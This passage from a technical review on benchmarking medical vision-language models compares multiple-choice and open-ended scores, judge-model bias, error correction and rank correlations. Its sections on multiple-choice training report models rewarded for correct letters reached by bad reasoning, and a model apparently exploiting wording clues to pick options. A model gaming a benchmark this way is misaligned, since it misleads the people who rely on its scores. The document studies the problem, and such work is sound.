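A model can raise its accuracy on answered cases by attempting only easy questions, so a fair report also gives its accuracy on all cases and its abstention rate. Abstention also affects the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores. A model that picks an option whenever it is given a list but declines to answer without one will have a larger gap than a model that always guesses.

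### Judges that grade their own family

A judge model might favour its own answers or those of related models. In ROUNDS, GPT-5-mini was both the judge and one of the models tested. The residents confirmed 7 of the 10 matches it accepted for its own answers (70%) and 39 of the 57 it accepted for other models' answers (68%). These rates are similar, but samples this small could reveal only a large bias.

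For the wound questions in *MORQA*, Yim and colleagues held back one doctor's answer to each question and graded it as if a model had written it. With GPT-4o as the judge, the doctors' English answers averaged 0.55 and GPT-4o's own answers averaged 0.61. Human experts preferred the doctors' answers, which had an acceptance score of 0.975, compared with 0.86 for GPT-4o's. However, GPT-4o's answers had three references to match and the doctors' had two. ROUGE-L, which only compares words, also scored GPT-4o's answers slightly higher. The judge may therefore have favoured conventional wording rather than answers from its own model family.

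MMBU has the same possible conflict. D'Cunha and colleagues used a Qwen judge in a main comparison that included several Qwen models. In their second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 graded other Claude models, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first on all three tasks that needed a judge. That result is not in itself a sign of bias, because Claude Opus 5.5 also beat GPT-6 Astra on every closed task, which a program scores. GPT-6 Astra was ahead on open object detection, where a program checks the coordinates. A tester can look for favouritism by having a judge from an unrelated model family grade the same answers and asking people to settle the cases where the two judges disagree.

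### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Let t be the true share of correct answers. Let r be the false-reject rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and a the false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge then reports

measured score = t × (1 − r) + (1 − t) × a

Suppose a model's true scores are 70% with options and 50% without them, so that the format gap is 20 points. The MMMU error rates from ReVeL show what two good graders would make of the open answers:

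- The judge alone has r = 0 and a = 0.054. It reports 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.054, or about 53%, and the gap appears to be 17 points.
- Rules and judge together have r = 0.068 and a = 0.013. They report 0.50 × 0.932 + 0.50 × 0.013, or about 47%, and the gap appears to be 23 points.

Both graders are correct at least 96% of the time, but their estimates of the gap differ by more than 5 points. False accepts raise the scores of weak models most, because those models produce more wrong answers that the judge can accept. If the judge were the only grader, a model with a true score of 10% would appear to score about 15%.

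If r and a are known, solving the equation for t removes the error:

t = (measured score − a) / (1 − r − a)

For the judge alone, this gives (0.527 − 0.054) / 0.946 = 0.50, the true score. To estimate r and a, clinicians mark a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's decisions. The correction's accuracy depends on that sample, which should come from the same benchmark because error rates vary with the kind of answer.

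ROUNDS needs a different formula, because the reviewers drew equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers. The 68.7% confirmation rate does not mean that the judge accepts 31% of all wrong answers. It means that about 31% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If people confirm a share p of the accepted answers and find that a share q of the rejected ones were correct, then

t = measured score × p + (1 − measured score) × q

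ROUNDS used the judge only for answers that the text rule couldn't resolve, so the correction applies only to the judge's part of the score. Of the average open score of 57.0%, the rule accounts for 35.0 points and the judge for 22.0. If 68.7% of the judge's share is valid, that share falls to 15.1 points, and the few matches it missed add at most 0.6. The average open score then falls to between 50% and 51%, and the format gap grows from about 20 points to about 26.

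This is a rough estimate. The confirmation rate comes from only 35 accepted diagnoses, so the gap could plausibly be from about 23 to 30 points. Some of those diagnoses may come from other parts of the experiment, and the residents didn't check the rule's own matches. Estimating a confirmation rate of this size to within 5 points would take about 330 accepted answers.

Comparing models requires such a sample for each one. If the judge has the same error rates r and a for two models, its errors multiply the difference between their scores by 1 − r − a, which shrinks the difference but leaves the order unchanged. If the judge is more lenient with one model's style of answer, the order can be wrong.

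## Measuring how far the ranking changes

Models change rank between formats when providing answer options corrects a larger share of one model's failures than of another's. Someone choosing between systems needs to know how often this happens, which models it affects, and whether the same change would appear with new questions. A rank correlation partly answers this by comparing two orderings of the same models on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

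### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho depends on how many places each model moves, while Kendall's tau depends on how many pairs of models swap order. In the second MMBU experiment, D'Cunha and colleagues gave eight models fuller background on each image, and eight is few enough to calculate both measures by hand. These are the results for whole-image classification.

| Model | Rank with options | Rank without options | Places moved (d) | d² |
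|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 (58.0%) | 1 (32.2%) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 (55.3%) | 4 (26.2%) | −2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 (53.8%) | 5 (23.8%) | −2 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4 (53.4%) | 6 (22.8%) | −2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 (53.3%) | 3 (27.2%) | +2 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 (48.0%) | 7 (20.1%) | −1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 (46.9%) | 2 (28.3%) | +5 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8 (46.8%) | 8 (16.9%) | 0 | 0 |

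The last column adds up to 42. With n models,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 42 / (8 × 63) = 0.50

Eight models form 28 pairs. Of these, 20 have the same order in both formats and 8 swap, so

tau = (pairs in the same order − swapped pairs) / all pairs = (20 − 8) / 28 = 0.43

Tau is easier to interpret than rho, because (1 + tau) / 2 is the share of pairs that keep their order, here 71%. Rho uses squared rank changes, so one large change affects it strongly. GPT-6 Astra accounts for 25 of the 42 points in the last column. The other seven models alone have a rho of 0.79 and a tau of 0.71.

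If two models tie, both get the average of the ranks they occupy. Rho is then the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks, and a variant of tau called tau-b adjusts for ties.

Software usually prints a P value next to these numbers, which tests whether the two orders could be unrelated and is easy to misread. For a rho of 0.50 with eight models, P is about 0.2, mainly showing that eight models are too few to tell. A low P value would show only that the orders are not completely unrelated, not that the formats agree. When comparing formats, it is more useful to estimate how much two rankings would differ by chance if the true order were the same in both.

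### Separating real changes from noise

Chance alone can make models swap ranks often. Suppose model A is truly 2 points better than model B in both formats, and exactly one of them answers correctly on 30% of questions. On a test of 400 questions, B would score higher about 23% of the time. If the two formats used separate sets of 400 questions, the models would swap ranks in 36% of comparisons, even though the format made no difference. Using the same questions in both formats should reduce this, because a selection of questions that happens to favor one model tends to favor it in both.

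The bootstrap over patients that gives the interval for a format gap can also show which swaps in rank are larger than sampling noise. Each resample has to use the same patients for every model and both formats. For each pair of models, A and B, the tester computes A's lead over B with options and without them in every resample. A swap counts as real only if the 95% interval for one lead is entirely above zero and the interval for the other is entirely below.

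This rule is stricter than testing whether the lead changed, because a lead can shrink from 10 points to 3 without changing the order. Rho from the original scores is also better to report than the average rho of the resamples, because each resample adds noise that tends to make the two orders look less alike than they are.

Readers of a published table can rarely do this, because they don't have the individual answers. They can instead choose a margin in advance and treat models whose scores differ by less than that as tied.

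D'Cunha and colleagues give no intervals for the scores in the eight-model table, so the margin of error has to be estimated. The experiment had about 25,000 questions across four tasks in two formats. If they were evenly divided, each score would be based on about 3,100 questions. If two models differed on 30% of those questions, the difference between their scores would have a margin of error of about 2 points.

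If models within 2 points of each other count as tied, 10 of the 28 pairs are tied in at least one format. Of the other 18, 15 keep their order and 3 swap. All three swaps involve GPT-6 Astra, which trails Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol by 6 to 8 points when the models see answer options but leads them when they don't. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 5.5 without options is only 2.1 points, so that swap is borderline. Claude Opus 5 rises from fifth place with options to third without them, but only half a point separates third from fifth with options.

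GPT-6 Astra's seventh place is unusual, because it comes second with options on MMBU's other three tasks. Its low score here could reflect a real weakness or a formatting problem, since replies without a recognisable option count as wrong. D'Cunha and colleagues don't report how often this happened for each model, so someone would need to check the replies before concluding that options help GPT-6 Astra less than they help its rivals.

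The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, may also have favoured the three Claude models, which would raise them only in the open-ended ranking. As a group they show no overall shift, ranking first, second and fifth with options and first, third and fourth without. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, rose despite any such bias. But an error of only 3 or 4 points in Opus 5's favour would explain its open-ended lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

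### How much agreement to expect

Even two tests in the same format won't rank models identically, which limits how well two formats can agree in practice. MMBU has data for estimating this limit. D'Cunha and colleagues divided a set of open-ended questions into a public part of 3,162 and a private part of 9,303, and they report scores on both parts for the eight models above and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The two rankings differ only in the order of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, which gives a rho of 0.98. The parts draw on somewhat different sources, so this is a fairly demanding check. GPT-6.1 Sol is third in both, but its published scores all come from open-ended questions, so we can't tell from them whether its rank depends on the format.

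Agreement between formats comes close to this limit when each score is an average over several tasks. The table gives rho for the eight models on each of MMBU's four tasks and on their average.

| Task | rho between formats | tau between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image classification | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Naming marked regions, detection datasets | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Naming marked regions, segmentation datasets | 0.79 | 0.64 |
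| Object detection | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Average of the four tasks | 0.93 | – |

Some of the reordering on single tasks therefore cancels out in the average. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest average in both formats and Qwen3.8-27B the lowest, so either format would lead someone who wants a good all-round model to the same choice from this group. The average is a poor guide for choosing a model for one particular task. On object detection, for instance, GPT-6 Astra overtakes Opus 5.5 when the models have to write the coordinates themselves.

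### A larger comparison with error margins

The main MMBU comparison is better suited to finding real swaps because it covers 21 models and gives a 95% interval for every score. On whole-image classification, rho is 0.76 and tau is 0.54. Of the 210 model pairs, 48 swap order between formats.

The intervals can show which of these swaps are larger than the noise. If two scores have margins of w₁ and w₂, the margin on their difference is about √(w₁² + w₂²). This formula treats the scores as independent, but all the models answered the same questions, so the margin is probably a little too wide. In 17 of the 48 swaps, the difference exceeds this margin in both formats. A few of the 17 exceed it only slightly, and with 210 pairs to compare, one or two could be due to chance.

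Seven of the clear swaps involve GPT-5.4-mini, which falls from second place with answer options to twelfth without them, as its F1 score drops from 0.398 ± 0.017 to 0.067 ± 0.005. Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the models that overtake it, is clearly worse at choosing from a list (0.350 ± 0.010) but clearly better at naming what the image shows (0.111 ± 0.004).

InternVL3.5-8B moves up only one place, from fourth with options to third without. With options, it scores 0.017 below GPT-5.4-mini, just inside the margin of 0.018, so the two are effectively tied. Without options, it scores 0.110, more than 1.5 times GPT-5.4-mini's score. A buyer who saw only the multiple-choice scores would have no reason to prefer InternVL3.5-8B and might choose GPT-5.4-mini.

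The results for marked regions vary much more. Rho is 0.74 for regions from detection datasets but only 0.22 for those from segmentation datasets. On the segmentation datasets, LLaVA-v1.5-7B ranks fifth with options, at 0.331 ± 0.012, and twentieth without them, at 0.026 ± 0.003. MedGemma-4B falls from third to seventeenth. Both drops are far outside the error margins.

Yet the eight models in the second experiment had a rho of 0.79 on the same task. The two experiments used different models, prompts, judges and measures of accuracy, and any of these could explain the difference. In the main comparison, every open score on this task is below 0.09, so the open ranking depends on the small share of images that a model can name. In the second experiment, the open scores range from 29% to 52%. A rank correlation for MMBU is hard to interpret without the task, the models and the open scores.

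### Pathology questions

*PathOPEN*, which uses 157 pathology cases, also reports large changes in rank among six models. Patho-R1, a pathology model, ranks first on multiple-choice questions but fifth on open-ended ones. LLaVA-Med ranks fifth on multiple-choice questions but second on both open-ended and yes/no questions. Only InternVL3.5-8B has the same rank in all three formats.

| Comparison | rho | P |
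|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice and open-ended | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Multiple choice and yes/no | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Yes/no and open-ended | 0.26 | 0.62 |

These correlations are for PathOPEN's own questions. When the team averaged each model's results over three multiple-choice datasets and three open-ended ones, the correlation between the two formats fell to 0.20.

The ranks of Patho-R1 and LLaVA-Med seem to come from that wider average. If one of six models falls four places and another rises three, rho can't exceed 0.29, so those moves don't fit the rho of 0.54 on PathOPEN alone. In the wider average, the multiple-choice scores come from PathOPEN, PathMMU and PatchVQA, while the open-ended scores come from PathOPEN, Quilt-VQA and a filtered part of PathVQA, so some of the reordering may come from the datasets instead of the format.

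Six models are too few to establish whether the two formats' rankings are related. The P value would fall below 0.05 only if rho were at least 0.89, which requires nearly identical rankings. The paper says that the tests leave the relationship between the rankings uncertain and recommends reporting the formats separately.

Scoring the open answers with token F1 is a more serious weakness. The reference answers average about 23 words, but models that usually give a bare answer were limited to 16 tokens. Even if those tokens made 12 words that all appeared in a 23-word reference, the F1 would be only 0.69. LLaVA-Med could write 96 tokens, enough for an answer of the expected length. Patho-R1 could write 256, but it writes out its reasoning first, and every word of reasoning that isn't in the reference lowers its precision.

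A model's place in the open ranking may therefore depend as much on the length of its answers as on their accuracy. BERTScore gives almost the same ranking on PathOPEN (rho = 0.94), but it also measures similarity to the reference answer and would share some of that bias. Having a judge model or a pathologist mark the same answers as right or wrong would give much stronger evidence.

### A change of leader on exam questions

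On CareQA-Vision, the Spanish exam benchmark, the best open-weight model depends on the format. Guasch-Martí and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6 | 74.6 |
| Aloe-Vision-72B | 77.6 | 49.6 |
| GLM-4.5V | 72.7 | 64.7 |

GPT-5.2 ranks first in both formats, so the change in ranking affects only people who need a model they can run on their own computers. Among those models, Aloe-Vision-72B leads by 5 points in the multiple-choice format, while GLM-4.5V leads by 15 points in the open-ended format.

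GLM-4.5V's lead on the open questions is more reliable than Aloe-Vision-72B's lead on the multiple-choice questions. Aloe-Vision-72B is ahead by only 8 of 165 multiple-choice questions, or about 5 points. The margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the models are too close to separate. On the 136 open questions, the margin is at most 12 points, and GLM-4.5V's lead exceeds it. The scores therefore show a clear gap between the models on the open questions, but they don't establish a change of leader. Because the two formats use different questions, the comparison also can't show how much of the difference in results is due to format.

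Three judge models, none from GLM-4.5V's family, graded the open answers by majority vote. Guasch-Martí and colleagues found good agreement between these votes and medical experts' marks, but only for answers from one model, a variant of Aloe-Vision-72B. They also mention a possible bias towards longer answers. A check on GLM-4.5V's answers would show whether such a bias contributed to its lead.

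Across all 19 models, rho is 0.91. It is this high partly because the models differ greatly in ability, with multiple-choice scores from 47% to 81%, and any reasonable test would rank the strongest above the weakest. Among the six models that score above 70% on multiple choice, rho falls to about 0.75. Buyers usually choose from a shortlist of strong models, so the correlation across all 19 overstates how interchangeable the formats are for that decision.

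### Conflicting results from general images

Two studies of everyday images reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether multiple-choice questions can stand in for open-ended ones.

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on three datasets in both formats. A judge model graded the open answers. Tau between the two rankings was 0.09 on A-OKVQA (general knowledge), 0.52 on HRBench-4K (high-resolution photographs) and 0.67 on V*Bench (small details), so about 55%, 76% and 83% of model pairs kept their order. The researchers conclude that multiple choice is a separate kind of test and not a direct measure of open-ended performance.

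Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, instead converted open-ended questions to multiple choice. Their system, AutoConverter, uses GPT-4o to write three plausible distractors for each question, then checks that none is also correct. They compared models' multiple-choice and open-ended scores, using a GPT-4o judge that agreed closely with people (0.95) to grade the open-ended answers. They also scored those answers with simple word-matching rules.

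| Dataset | Multiple choice and judged open answers | Rule-scored and judged open answers |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| OKVQA | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| VizWiz | 0.97 | 0.00 |

This evidence suggests that a multiple-choice test predicts the judged ranking far better than a poorly scored open-ended test does. The scoring rules rejected answers such as "Two sinks" when the reference was "2". They gave GPT-4o 32% on VQAv2, while people who corrected the marking put its accuracy at 88%. PathOPEN's open-ended ranking may be unreliable for the same reason, since it depends on similar word matching.

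The choice of statistic explains part of the disagreement. Tau is usually smaller than rho for the same data, as the MMBU results show. If scores follow a normal distribution, a tau of 0.52 corresponds to a rho of about 0.71, and a tau of 0.67 to about 0.86. These are almost the same as AutoConverter's results on OKVQA and VQAv2. The conversion is rough with only seven models, but after it, only the A-OKVQA result, with an equivalent rho of about 0.13, still conflicts.

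One of several likely reasons for the low figure on A-OKVQA is that some of the open scores are nearly tied. Gemma-3, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OV score 32.0%, 33.2% and 33.5% on a test of 1,145 questions. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the order of these three models in the open ranking is close to arbitrary.

The layout of the options also affected the multiple-choice scores. Rosenthal and colleagues tried 48 layouts, which differed only in the labels (such as A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation after them and the way the prompt separated the options. They rotated the order of the options to remove any effect of position. With each option on its own line, LLaVA-OV scored 90.7% on A-OKVQA with the labels "(A)", "(B)" and so on, but 42.4% with "(a)", "(b)" and so on.

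They trace much of this to how models split text into tokens. Some models' tokenisers merge the bracket and the letter into one token, so the letter the model must answer with never appears as its own token in the prompt. Gemma-3, whose tokeniser always keeps the two separate, had the scores that varied least.

The multiple-choice scores in the comparison with open answers appear to be averages over all 48 layouts. LLaVA-OV ranks third with an average of 81.3%, but it scores about 91% and ranks first in several ordinary layouts. The multiple-choice ranking on A-OKVQA therefore partly reflects how well each model handles unusual labels. Zhang and colleagues (not the PMC-VQA team) used one plain layout, with the labels "A." to "D.". A medical tester should run the multiple-choice version in at least two layouts and check whether the ranking changes between them before attributing a change of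 rank to the removal of options.

Where the questions came from probably matters as well. The questions in AutoConverter's three datasets were originally open-ended, so they all made sense without options. A-OKVQA's questions came with options, and Rosenthal and colleagues turned the correct option into a reference answer. They checked that each reference had the same meaning as the original option, but they don't describe removing questions with several good answers. V*Bench already had open-ended reference answers and had the highest agreement of the three.

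Many medical benchmarks resemble A-OKVQA in this respect. MedXpertQA and CareQA-Vision, for example, take their questions from multiple-choice exams. AutoConverter's high correlations are therefore evidence that multiple choice can rank models well when the questions stand on their own, the distractors are plausible and the judge is reliable, but not that an ordinary medical exam will rank them equally well.

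The same study also suggests that changing the judge affects scores more than rankings. Two versions of GPT-4o graded longer answers from 12 models. The newer version gave scores about 6% higher, but both ranked the models in the same order. Scores from papers that used different judges are therefore hard to compare.

Rank correlation can be high even when a model's position changes enough to matter to a particular buyer. With 12 models, rho would still be 0.85 if one model fell six places and the other 11 kept their order. A buyer choosing between that model and one that overtook it would get the wrong answer from the multiple-choice ranking. For comparing two specific models, the difference between their scores in each format, with its interval, is more useful than a correlation across all the models.

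## Which kinds of model lose most

Medical models, small models and models trained on multiple-choice questions might all depend on answer options more than other models do. The evidence is mixed for medical and small models. It is stronger for models trained only on multiple-choice questions, whose open-ended answers can get worse while their multiple-choice scores rise.

MMBU's main comparison includes 7 medical models, 9 general open-weight models and 5 commercial models. When the answer options are removed from whole-image classification, the commercial models lose the most, with an average drop of 0.304 in F1. The medical models lose 0.222 and the general open-weight models 0.221. The commercial models lose more because they score higher with options. Relative to their scores with options, the three groups lose nearly the same share, between 77% and 81%.

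### Specialist models and the models they came from

Those averages mix models of different sizes and ages. A fairer test compares each specialist with the general model its developers started from, so that medical training is the main difference. D'Cunha and colleagues compare six such pairs, and the table gives the specialist's F1 first and the general model's second. Lingshu is a family of medical models built on Qwen2.5-VL.

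| Specialist and general model | Whole image, closed | Whole image, open | Segmented region, closed | Segmented region, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, Gemma-3-4B | 0.317, 0.296 | 0.041, 0.042 | 0.402, 0.323 | 0.043, 0.050 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, Gemma-3-4B | 0.278, 0.296 | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.322, 0.323 | 0.044, 0.050 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0.157, 0.254 | 0.018, 0.014 | 0.250, 0.331 | 0.024, 0.026 |
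| Lingshu-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.150, 0.249 | 0.047, 0.043 | 0.170, 0.289 | 0.037, 0.046 |
| Lingshu-32B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.333, 0.320 | 0.061, 0.076 | 0.311, 0.267 | 0.053, 0.064 |
| OctoMed-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.351, 0.249 | 0.086, 0.043 | 0.258, 0.289 | 0.067, 0.046 |

With the third classification task, on regions from detection datasets, there are 18 comparisons. The specialist has the larger format gap in nine and the smaller gap in nine, so medical training doesn't consistently widen the gap.

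Among the medical models, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-32B have larger gaps than their general counterparts on all three tasks, while LLaVA-Med and Lingshu-7B have smaller ones. On whole images, LLaVA-Med and Lingshu-7B score below the random baseline of 0.199 even with options, so their scores have little room to fall when the options are removed.

On segmented regions, MedGemma-4B beats Gemma-3-4B by 0.079 with answer options, far more than the margin of error, but scores 0.007 lower without them. Removing the options moves MedGemma-4B from third to seventeenth place among the 21 models and Gemma-3-4B from sixth to fourteenth. Much of MedGemma-4B's drop therefore seems to be shared across the Gemma family rather than caused by its medical training.

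The open-ended scores on this task are also too close to zero to separate models well. The tenth-place model scores 0.064, and MedGemma-4B, in seventeenth place, scores 0.043. The difference of 0.007 between MedGemma-4B and Gemma-3-4B is slightly larger than sampling error, but the judge could have caused it by wrongly accepting 0.7% more of Gemma's wrong answers. On whole images, LLaVA-Med clearly trails LLaVA-v1.5 with options, and its lead of 0.004 without them is so small that it is better read as a tie.

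Lingshu-32B is a somewhat stronger example of a specialist that does better only with options. On both tasks in the table, it beats Qwen2.5-VL-32B with options and trails it without them, and all four differences exceed the margin of error. By contrast, OctoMed-7B trails Qwen2.5-VL-7B on segmented regions with options but leads without them. On whole images, its open-ended score is twice that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

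*Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared LLaVA-Med with the general LLaVA on four other datasets. The closed questions have yes/no answers. The open questions are different ones, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 100. Because the questions and grading differ, the scores show only whether LLaVA-Med leads in both formats. The table gives its lead in points before and after both models were trained on the dataset in question. The results after training are from the better of two training methods.

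| Dataset | Yes/no, before | Open, before | Yes/no, after | Open, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | +9.6 | +2.8 | +7.6 | +2.9 |
| SLAKE | −6.3 | −2.2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| PathVQA | +2.7 | +6.8 | +0.9 | +2.5 |
| FairVLMed (eye scans) | +19.3 | +3.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Before the extra training, the same model led in both formats on every dataset. Its largest lead, 19.3 points on FairVLMed, was partly due to LLaVA scoring 45.4% on yes/no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing. After training, most of the leads shrank to less than 3 points, so a general model with some training on the task was nearly as good as the specialist in either format. Both models are old, and results may differ for current ones.

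### Small models

A small model might recognise a diagnosis in a list but lack the knowledge to produce it. If so, the gap should shrink as models grow. D'Cunha and colleagues tested two general model families at three sizes each. These are the results for whole-image classification.

| Model | Closed | Open | Gap | Share of closed score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.109 | 0.025 | 0.084 | 23% |
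| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.249 | 0.043 | 0.206 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.320 | 0.076 | 0.243 | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.293 | 0.079 | 0.214 | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.321 | 0.088 | 0.233 | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.350 | 0.111 | 0.240 | 32% |

The gap in points grows with model size, contrary to the prediction. The share of the closed score that models retain rises with size in the newer family but follows no clear pattern in the older one. On marked regions, the 32B models lose less than the 7B and 8B ones. On the rewritten MMMU questions, InternVL3-8B likewise lost more than its 78B version. Whether small models lose more therefore depends on the benchmark and on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the closed score.

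In ReMedQA, Cocchieri and colleagues tested 11 language models on text-only medical exam questions with and without their four options. All five large models scored 2.5 to 4.8 points lower without options, but the six small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) all scored higher.

| Small model | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.6 | 70.6 | +5.0 |
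| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 65.4 | 72.0 | +6.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.2 | 73.1 | +8.9 |
| MediPhi-3.8B (medical) | 62.6 | 72.1 | +9.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6 | 67.5 | +11.9 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 64.6 | 69.9 | +5.3 |

Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests underestimate small models, because plausible wrong options can distract them. A model that would have written the right answer may choose a wrong one when three alternatives are offered alongside it.

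Lenient grading could produce the same pattern, since it helps weak models most. ReMedQA's first judge could match an answer to an option too generously, and its second could give credit for an answer that matched no option, which can't happen in the multiple-choice test. Leniency alone would explain the whole difference only if the judges marked about 15% of MedGemma-4B's wrong answers as correct, and about 27% of Gemma-3-4B's.

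Errors on that scale seem unlikely for Gemma-3-4B, because people who checked 300 of the first judge's matches agreed with 95.5% of them. For models with smaller differences, the judge's leniency could explain much more of the difference. The large models' losses are also suspiciously small compared with the average gap of about 20 points in ROUNDS, where the judge was lenient too. The finding that small models do better without options needs replication with stricter grading. It may not extend to images, because in MMBU no model of any size scored higher without options on any of the three classification tasks.

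On ReMedQA, MedGemma leads Gemma-3-4B by 9.0 points with answer options and by 2.4 points without them. The pair showed the same pattern on MMBU's images, so much of MedGemma's gain from medical training appears to be skill at choosing between given answers. The other two medical models in the table differ from their general counterparts by less than 2 points in either format.

### Models trained on multiple-choice questions

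Training experiments can test the cause more directly than comparisons between finished models. Liu and colleagues, who developed ReVeL, trained Qwen2.5-VL on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from ViRL, a general collection of visual reasoning problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

After training, the 7B model's MMMU score rose from 51.6% to 56.4% with answer options but fell from 21.4% to 17.1% without them. The gap between the two formats grew by 9 points, and the multiple-choice score alone would have made the training look successful.

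The likely reason is that the reward depends only on the final letter. In an example from the paper, the model rules out the wrong options for bad reasons, arrives at the right letter and earns the full reward. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

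A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future. A model that guesses on all eight attempts at a four-option question has about a 90% chance of getting at least one right. If two are right, each has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.6.

Over thousands of training questions, the effects of lucky guesses cancel out because no letter is consistently correct. But if picking the longest option, or rejecting any option containing "always", works slightly more often than guessing, training will strengthen that habit. These habits don't help the model answer open-ended questions, which have no options to choose from.

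The drop in the open score is less certain than the rise in the closed one. The 3B model's open score on MMMU fell only from 11.8% to 11.6%, and both models lost less than 1 point on the open version of MMLU-Pro. If the MMMU score comes from the roughly 400 questions that passed the filter for open-ended use, the 7B model's 4.3-point drop is about as large as its margin of error.

Another experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence. It averages scores across four benchmarks, uses ReVeL's rewritten questions for the open-ended scores, and compares several kinds of training data.

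| Training data | 7B, multiple choice (%) | 7B, open (%) | 3B, multiple choice (%) | 3B, open (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 28.5 | 36.6 | 21.3 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 47.8 | 24.7 | 40.5 | 19.7 |
| Multiple-choice and open questions | 47.8 | 29.5 | 41.8 | 21.8 |
| Multiple-choice questions rewritten as open | 46.8 | 34.0 | 40.7 | 28.0 |

Training on multiple-choice questions alone raised closed scores and lowered open scores for both model sizes. Training on the same kind of question rewritten in open form raised both scores, and the 7B model's closed score was within a point of its score after multiple-choice training. Adding ordinary open questions to the multiple-choice ones prevented the loss. The harm therefore seems to come from training on only one format.

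Some of the gain from rewriting reflects familiarity with the test format, because models trained on ReVeL's questions practise marking each option true or false. About half of the rewritten EMMA questions use this layout, and EMMA accounted for nearly half of the 3B model's total gain. But both models also gained 4 to 5 points on MMMU and MMLU-Pro, where fewer than a fifth of the questions use it. None of the training was specifically medical.

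Teams in the MedReason 2026 competition built systems to answer both multiple-choice and open-ended questions about medical images. *Option-Aware Retrieval and Task-Specific VLM Adaptation for Medical VQA* (Kirscher, Koser and Pirk, 2026) describes an entry that scored 93.2% on multiple choice, compared with 29.4% for the organisers' baseline. But the entry did worse than the baseline on open-ended questions, scoring 1.245 out of 4 for agreement with the reference answer (baseline 1.588) and 1.995 out of 4 for visual accuracy (baseline 2.696).

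The entry's lower open-ended scores can't be attributed to multiple-choice training, because it used separate adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model) for multiple-choice and open questions, each trained on the type it handled. The baseline was also a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B without fine-tuning, while the entry used the 3B version. The lower scores could come from the entry's smaller size, from weak open-ended training on only 1,024 examples, or from the similar past cases that the system inserted into each prompt.

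An earlier version of the entry used the multiple-choice adapter for open questions. One reviewer read 20 of its answers and found that 14 described the wrong kind of scan or the wrong body part. The final version made these mistakes in 6 of 20 answers. The difference fits the idea that multiple-choice training harms open answers, but the team had also changed the prompts and the adapter, so the comparison can't show the cause.

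The multiple-choice result is suspect for a different reason. Before training, the 3B model scored 25.0% on 200 five-option practice questions. After 250 training steps on 4,096 examples, it scored 93.5% without any inserted cases. So little training is unlikely to have taught it to read medical images that well.

Another result from Kirscher and colleagues suggests that the trained model may instead have learned to pick out correct options from clues such as their wording. A simple program scored 57.5% by comparing the wording of each option with correct answers from the training set, without using the image or the question text. The correct options must therefore have been recognisable to a large extent from their wording. A version that also used details such as the imaging method and the organ reached 74.5%, although the team chose it after seeing the results. The team didn't run a no-image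 test on the trained model, so it is unclear how much the model relied on such clues.

The competition's overall results show the same pattern. Of the 16 ranked teams, 15 beat the baseline on multiple choice, but only one beat it on visual accuracy in the open-ended part. Teams evidently found it much easier to raise multiple-choice scores than to improve image descriptions.

Training on many multiple-choice questions doesn't always make open-ended answers worse. In *OPENMEDREASON*, Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 446,000 medical examples. The largest part, 196,000 examples, has only closed answers, and each example comes with a written explanation based on a scientific article. After this training and a short stage of reinforcement learning, the model's average token F1 on the open questions of VQA-RAD and SLAKE rose from 34.2% to 54.7%.

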